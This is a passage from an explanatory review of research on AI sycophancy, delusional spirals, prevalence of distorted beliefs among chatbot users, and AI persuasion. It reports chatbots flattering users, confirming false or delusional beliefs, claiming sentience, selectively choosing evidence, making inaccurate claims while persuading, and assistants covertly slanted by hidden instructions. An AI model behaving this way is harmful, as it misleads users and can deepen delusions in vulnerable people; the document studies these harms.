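average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | d₀) × [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / p(d₁ | d₀)] = p(h | d₀)

The sum runs over every example the assistant could give. The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule, which gives a person's new belief in h after seeing the example. The term before it is how often the assistant gives that example across everyone's guesses. People guess each hypothesis in proportion to how plausible they find it, so the examples turn up exactly as often as people expected, and the two p(d₁ | d₀) terms cancel. The probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1, so the sum equals the belief in h that people started with.

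Suppose 100 people know that a bag of balls is either 80% red or 80% blue and think both equally likely. The bag is actually mostly blue. Fifty people guess red and fifty guess blue, and a sycophantic assistant shows each of them a ball from a bag that matches their guess. Everyone is now 80% sure of one colour, but half of them are sure of the wrong one, so the average belief that the bag is mostly blue is still 50%. If the assistant had drawn from the real bag, about 80 people would have seen a blue ball, and the average belief in blue would have risen to 68%.

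If the assistant keeps choosing examples that match the original guess, the fifty people who said red will end up almost certain and wrong. The error comes from treating the examples as independent of the guess. Someone who knew how the assistant chose the examples would learn nothing from them and stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths can explain the error without assuming that people are vain or notice only what suits them.

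### An experiment with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, showed each participant the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked what rule they followed. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two". The real rule was only that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw another sequence. The researchers divided them among five versions of the chatbot:

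| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that contradicted the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

With the default chatbot, participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and last rounds, although about 94% of them ended with the wrong rule. It rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot deliberately confirmed their hypotheses. It fell by 20.6 points when the chatbot contradicted them and by 56.8 points when the sequences were random. Random sequences also helped more people find the rule, but most were still wrong, so their loss of confidence was reasonable.

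The chatbot's sequences fitted the real rule, so someone who checked 8, 10, 12 for errors would have found none. The problem was that the chatbot left out sequences such as 2, 8, 14. Flattery doesn't seem to have been the cause, since people who got praise found the rule at least as often as those with the default chatbot.

The results on confidence are stronger than those on whether participants found the rule. Participants found it less often if the chatbot confirmed their hypotheses than if it contradicted them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between the default chatbot and random sequences was striking, but the researchers had not included that comparison in the hypotheses they registered in advance.

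Drop-out was also higher in the random condition, where 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose hypotheses the chatbot confirmed, perhaps because the random sequences frustrated them. If a similar share gave no final hypothesis, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate in the random condition would drop from 29.5% to about 25%. Even if each missing person had become 50 points more confident, average confidence would still have fallen by about 40 points, so drop-out alone is unlikely to explain the results.

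More importantly, the puzzle may not resemble anything people ask assistants about. It took about five minutes, nothing important depended on it, and the chatbot was the only source of evidence, whereas a person with a theory about their health can look it up elsewhere or ask a doctor. The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot, so it shows that the default assistant was much worse than a neutral source of examples but can't show whether it was worse than having no assistant.

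### Politics and personal conflicts

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar effect on beliefs people actually hold. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. This matches the account of Batista and Griffiths, in which the harm comes from the choice of evidence, so a company could remove the compliments without fixing most of the problem.

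Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also became more convinced that they were better than average in intelligence and empathy.

Personal disputes rarely have a correct answer that an experimenter can check, but researchers can compare a model's judgments with other people's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current rates may differ.

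The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the critical chatbot's users did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%.

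Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, by 6–8% for competence and 6–9% for integrity, and were 13% more willing to come back to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Participants' judgments of the conflict did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. One likely reason for the effect is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

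These experiments compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments show that the chatbot's attitude matters, but as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, they leave open how its users would have compared with people who had no AI advice. The sycophantic version may have made people more stubborn, or the critical one may have persuaded them to apologise.

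### Are people worse off than without an assistant?

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing comparison in a study of about 1,500 Americans. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after a few minutes with a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking with a chatbot whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

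The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices varied), even though 62% of the arguments it gave supported the user's leaning. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, they should have moved further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted. People did become surer, but in this case they had some reason to, because the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

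Sycophancy removed this benefit. When 77% of the arguments supported the user, choices were about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. An ordinary assistant seems to help by giving users information, and it seems to help less the more it selects that information to please them.

This may also explain why the experiments' results differ. In the number puzzle, the default chatbot gave participants almost nothing that could have changed their minds. In the economic decisions, 38% of the chatbot's arguments went against the user, and it could explain how to do a calculation. Conlon and Schwardmann also think that experienced users expect some flattery and allow for it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users, but they may differ in other ways. Most participants also probably cared less about a hypothetical tax bill than they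 would about a quarrel with a sister.

The evidence is also mixed on whether people want more flattery. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues found that people clearly preferred sycophantic chatbots to critical ones. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people liked the extra-sycophantic version slightly less than the ordinary one. People may like about as much agreement as assistants already give them. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make their assistants more or less sycophantic.

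### What reduces the effect?

Pulipaka and colleagues found that simply instructing models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But the replies became colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misrepresented users' feelings in 42% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5% without the instruction. A longer instruction that also asked for proportionate warmth cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in four models without this side effect. However, the researchers wrote that instruction to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

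Developers can also change the training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse. They did not train a model this way. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief just by leaving out objections.

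Users also have some influence over how readily an assistant agrees with them. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14% when the user seemed to welcome it, so the people who most need correcting are the least likely to get it. Asking for the best case against one's view would probably help, as would asking the question without revealing a view, since the assistant then has no guess to match.

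### Do the effects of a conversation last?

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. Batista and Griffiths measured confidence within minutes, and Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do about a conflict, not what they later did. People might change their minds by the next morning or after talking to a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the chatbot's effect grew or faded over ten decisions, but the decisions took only about an hour and concerned unrelated subjects.

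Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their five studies covered 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations, and one lasted three weeks with a sample representative of the US population. They report that sycophantic AI gave people emotional support straight away and, with repeated use over time, changed how they approached their closest relationships. A person may recover quickly from one flattering conversation if they then go back to their friends, but someone who returns to the assistant after every argument has fewer chances to hear the other side.

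## How do some conversations end in delusion, and how often?

In some cases, false confidence grows into a delusion, a fixed belief that conflicting evidence does not change. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which the assistant keeps confirming a false belief and the user grows more certain of it. The popular name, "AI psychosis", is not a diagnosis, and it can mislead because psychosis often involves hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions.

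### A documented case

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe the case of a 26-year-old woman as new-onset psychosis. She had no history of psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and little sleep). Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she came to believe she could communicate with him. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she turned to a chatbot after a period without sleep, hoping it could bring him back in digital form. The chatbot told her "You're not crazy" and said she was "at the edge of something".

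The woman had worked on large language models, so technical knowledge did not protect her. Grief and lack of sleep may have contributed to her illness. The chatbot encouraged her delusion, but nobody can say whether she would have stayed well if she had not used it.

Larger collections of chat logs show similar encouragement. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them. They labelled the messages with a language model and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

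Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or a chatbot's safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary users, and they left out logs without signs of delusion. Their study therefore describes what happens in a delusional spiral, but can't show which features distinguish it from a harmless long conversation.

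### How a rational user can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to ask whether sycophancy alone could produce a spiral. In their example, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Suppose that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, with a probability that matches her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
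2. The assistant privately gathers two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The assistant chooses what to report. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
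4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the assistant picked at random. The next round then starts from her new belief.

Evidence of danger would turn up 3/5 of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 of the time if they were safe. Each such report therefore multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. If she hears n more reports of danger than of safety, then

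new odds = old odds × 1.5ⁿ

If she starts at even odds (50%), 12 net confirmations raise them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2% certainty. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when a user becomes 99% certain of the false belief.

Her own statements make those confirmations more likely. If q is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next answer supports it is

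π × q + (1 − π) × 2/5

Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π between 50% and 70% in leading models. If π is 60%, an undecided user has a 46% chance of hearing from the assistant that vaccines are dangerous. If she hears this once, her belief that they are dangerous rises to 60%, and the chance that the next answer says the same rises to 52%. By the time she is 90% sure, that chance is 70%. A little bad luck at the start can therefore lead her towards the false belief, even though the assistant isn't trying to convince her of anything.

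The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the assistant was never sycophantic, very few users spiralled into delusion. The share who did was clearly higher even at 10% sycophancy, and it reached 50% at 100% sycophancy. At 100%, the assistant's answers carry no information about the world, so users become certain of whichever side they favoured early on. An assistant that made random false claims also misled people, but less often, because its errors did not depend on what the user already believed.

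As in Batista and Griffiths' model, the user is wrong only about how the assistant chooses its evidence. The obvious remedies are to make the assistant truthful or to tell the user about its bias.

### Would truthful answers or a warning help?

A truthful assistant can still mislead by selection, as in the number puzzle. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic assistant can look through its two pieces of evidence for one that agrees. It will find one 64% of the time (1 − 3/5 × 3/5), while a piece picked at random would agree 40% of the time. If the user is already 99% sure of the false belief and the chance of a sycophantic answer (π) is 60%, the next answer supports that belief 54% of the time. The figure would be 75% if the assistant could invent evidence. The truthful assistant gives her a better chance of recovering, but its answers still support the false belief more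 often than not. In the simulations, truthful assistants caused fewer spirals, but the rate still rose with sycophancy.

Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic but not how often (π). She uses its answers to infer both π and the truth about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial assistant when π was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, she could tell that the assistant was just agreeing with her and stopped relying on it. A moderately sycophantic assistant is harder to detect because many of its answers are informative.

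Combining the two remedies did not end the spirals either. For a user who had been warned, a truthful assistant was more misleading than one that invented evidence, probably because a biased selection of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

The remaining risk is small in the model. Someone who correctly understands how the assistant works should be wrong only about 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. So if she starts at 50%, she can become 99% sure of the false belief in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. A warning that gave people this understanding would prevent most spirals.

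Real warnings probably won't work as well. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept growing.

### What the model leaves out

The simulated user starts with 50% confidence in the belief, which suits an open question better than a bizarre idea. Someone who thought she had a one-in-a-million chance of being a prophet would need 46 net confirmations to reach 99%. She would also almost never state the belief, so the assistant would have little to confirm. Chandra and colleagues found that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals at every level of sycophancy. The model can explain how a suspicion grows, but not why someone first takes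 an outlandish idea seriously.

It also leaves out the rest of the user's life, including friends who might contradict her, illness, lack of sleep and attachment to the assistant. She treats every answer as new evidence of the same strength, whereas a real person might give less weight to the tenth repetition. Chandra and colleagues note that real cases often involve other symptoms, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people. Their simulations show that sycophancy can be enough to cause a spiral under certain assumptions, but they don't measure how often this happens.

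### How often do assistants encourage distorted beliefs?

The largest count comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who studied 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They took a random sample of consumer use from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also contributed to *Gradual Disempowerment*. In this study, however, disempowerment has a narrower meaning. It concerns what happens to one person in one situation, and a conversation can be disempowering in three ways:

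- Reality distortion makes the user's beliefs less accurate.
- Value judgment distortion leads the user to judgments that don't reflect their own values.
- Action distortion leads the user to act against their own values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a wrong statistic would be mild, while inventing information or confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them would be severe.

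AI models read the conversations instead of researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the remaining 110,233. The researchers compared its ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. A separate check suggested that the first filter had wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

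Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic reports severe value judgment distortion in about 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

The severe category is broader than delusion. One example in the rating instructions is an assistant that encourages a user to invest their life savings on the theory that the phases of the moon predict the price of Bitcoin. Small classifier errors could also inflate the rate. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of all the conversations it marked severe, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule out that error rate.

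In the paper, risk was most common in conversations about personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Signs of risk were also more common when users treated Claude as an authority, were strongly attached to it, depended on it or were in a vulnerable state. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

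The conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential broadly resembled the simulated spirals. Claude usually contributed by validating users' existing beliefs, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and rarely by inventing facts. Most users asked for this validation and built on it, and few tested their beliefs against reality. In most groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, so a typical case may be more like a mistaken theory about an ex-partner than a belief in secret agents.

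### From a small rate to a large daily count

Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rate they found for Claude,

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential. This assumes that other assistants behave like Claude and attract similar users, which the researchers themselves doubt. It also counts conversations and not people, and one person in a long spiral may account for many of them.

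A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any, because the user may be testing the assistant, lose interest the next day, or have a relative who talks them out of it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting someone. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. In another 0.018%, users had apparently acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted.

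Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because most people never return to tell an assistant what happened next. But they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this classifier against, so false alarms could also make the figures too high. Transcripts also can't show what users would have believed without the assistant, since someone who leaves convinced that a neighbour is spying on them may have arrived with that belief.

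### Why the rate rose, and why users approve

To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period and rose sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the increase was spread over several months, so the new models are unlikely to fully explain it.

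People also began to discuss more personal topics, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Better models could also have raised the rate by drawing fewer complaints about mistakes. For example, if 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about mistakes, cutting the complaints to 200 would raise the share with disempowerment potential from 3% to 4.3%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

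Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, perhaps because they had come to regret it. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly. People usually don't know when something they believe is false, so a company that relied on ratings to find its worst conversations would tend to miss these cases.

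Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, but Anthropic's own reward model was less biased towards disempowering replies than Claude's users were. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite such replies, then had a standard reward model choose the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so on this test the reward model did little to encourage or discourage them.

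### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts people instead of conversations. In October, the company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the two groups overlap. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

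OpenAI warns that catching rare cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 500 people in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people, the reported rate would be 0.07%, and three in seven of those flagged would be false alarms. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that the reported rate doesn't show whether these users have psychosis or AI-associated delusions.

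OpenAI measured how many users show these signs, not how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Some people in any large population have psychosis or mania, and some of them will use a popular chatbot. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had greatly improved its replies. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, automated graders judged 92% of the new version's replies acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from GPT-4o. But an independent study, JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, found high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies from all three versions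 of ChatGPT tested, according to a summary of the study. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes newer safeguards for risks that emerge gradually. ChatGPT can now use short, temporary notes about earlier conversations when someone may be in danger, which addresses a weakness of judging each message separately. The work focused on suicide, self-harm and violence, not delusions, and the announcement gives no new estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis.

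### What psychiatrists see

Clinical records give much lower numbers. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis.

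Bergson and colleagues say that their result converges with OpenAI's, but the available rates measure very different things:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with signs that the user adopted a false belief | 0.048% of conversations |
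| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a week |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose notes link chatbot use to worsening psychosis | 0.013% of mental health patients over about three years |

The hospital figure probably misses cases, because doctors don't record chatbot use they never ask about, and many people with delusions don't seek care. But it covers people already receiving mental health care, who are likely to be at higher risk than the public.

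Doctors' impressions also differ. The Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). But John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, told Harvard (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients that never came. Both impressions could be accurate if cases are rare and unevenly spread.

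### Does the chatbot cause the illness?

The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases. In six, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion, and in only three did it seem to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. Seventeen patients were in their first psychotic episode, but they hadn't necessarily been well before it, since 25 of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication.

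Early psychosis may make people especially receptive to an assistant's explanations. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage have confusing experiences and are "hungry for answers". A chatbot can offer an explanation at any hour, and a sycophantic chatbot will tend to offer the one the person already suspects.

Reports from outside hospitals are less clear about prior illness. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 of them, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The accounts mentioned earlier mental illness in 32% of cases and earlier psychosis in 6%. The first figure is probably too low,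 because the form for relatives and friends had no question about past diagnoses. Among people who reported their own experience, 55% mentioned an earlier diagnosis.

In most of the accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o and expanded ChatGPT's memory of past chats. The timing fits the idea that sycophancy contributed, but ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, which could also explain it. Morrin and colleagues say the accounts can't show how common such harm is or what caused it, because they come from people who chose to report harm to a support group.

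A delusion about AI does not by itself show that a conversation with AI produced it. Delusions have long involved the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues note a 1919 account of patients who believed an "influencing machine" was acting on them. At Vanderbilt, another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

A delusion can have several causes acting together. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose mania was brought on by a substance, while a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a person's vulnerabilities and pattern of use combine with features of the chatbot, such as sycophancy and false statements. If so, a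 reply that is harmless to most people could be dangerous to someone who is manic and hasn't slept.

Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, suggest that clinical cases are the visible extreme of milder changes across the population. The Claude data are compatible with this, since mild reality distortion potential was about 20 times as common as severe. But those ratings mostly describe what the assistant said, so they don't prove that people's minds changed to similarly varying degrees.

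Current evidence supports amplification better than it supports the claim that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots either cause or worsen psychosis. A person who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot, so heavy use may be an early symptom as well as a possible cause. Dated chat logs, matched with medical records, could help show whether the heavy use or the illness came first.

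## Do assistants shift opinions when no one has asked them to persuade?

A sycophantic assistant pushes people further towards what they already think. But an assistant can also have a slant of its own, from its training or from a company's hidden instructions, which may push all its users in the same direction. Experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people give a rough upper limit on how far a slant could shift opinions in one conversation. The effect in ordinary use is probably smaller, because people rarely argue with an assistant about policy.

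### What models can do when told to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments. They involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models instructed to persuade people of a particular position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o moved them by about 9.

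The number of factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

The claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under another instruction. The researchers estimate that a model with every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making models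 more persuasive rather than a cause of it, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better.

General ability had a fairly small effect on persuasiveness. Using ten times as much computing power in training would add an estimated 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A small open model with extra training in persuasion was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A model can therefore be persuasive even if it falls far short of the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies.

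*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. A conversation with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents by 20 percentage points on average. A campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5 points, although the video probably also gave people much less argument. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructions to use facts did not make every model more persuasive, and they cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

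AI can also be more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed but did not close the gap.

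When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, and whether they felt that a persuader had lied had almost no relation to how many of the persuader's claims were wrong. In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, relative to a control group, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7p.

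Other results are more modest. A six-minute chat moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring persuaded people much more than a single generic message. In all these experiments, the persuasion was certain to reach people because the researchers chose the topic and the participants had agreed to take part.

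The findings about facts are still relevant to ordinary use because assistants already give long answers full of factual claims. A slanted choice of facts could persuade people without looking like an argument.

### Writing with an assistant that leans one way

An AI assistant may present an argument to someone who only wants help with writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

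*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, call this "latent persuasion". The assistant makes some views easier to express than others, and a developer may build in this bias by accident. But the researchers deliberately made their assistant strongly biased, and it kept producing text for the same side even when the user argued the opposite. The experiment therefore shows what a strong bias can do, and an accidental one may have less effect.

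Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, repeated the test with newer models and other topics. In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with an assistant that favoured the tests. People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, as a third group did, had a weaker effect. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see that individuals had moved towards the assistant's side.

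Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the suggestions may be enough to change someone's opinion. The researchers don't yet know why opinions shift. People may infer their views from what they have written, adjust their views to match it, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. Only the last explanation easily accounts for a shift in people who rejected every suggestion.

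Most users did not notice the slant. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Judging the assistant's suggestions became a central part of writing and left people less room for their own ideas, but they still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

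Warnings did not help in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, whether people received them before or after writing. Labels on political messages may be equally weak. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Most believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were. Other research is more encouraging. In one study, a short lesson about AI gave some protection against political persuasion.

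### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

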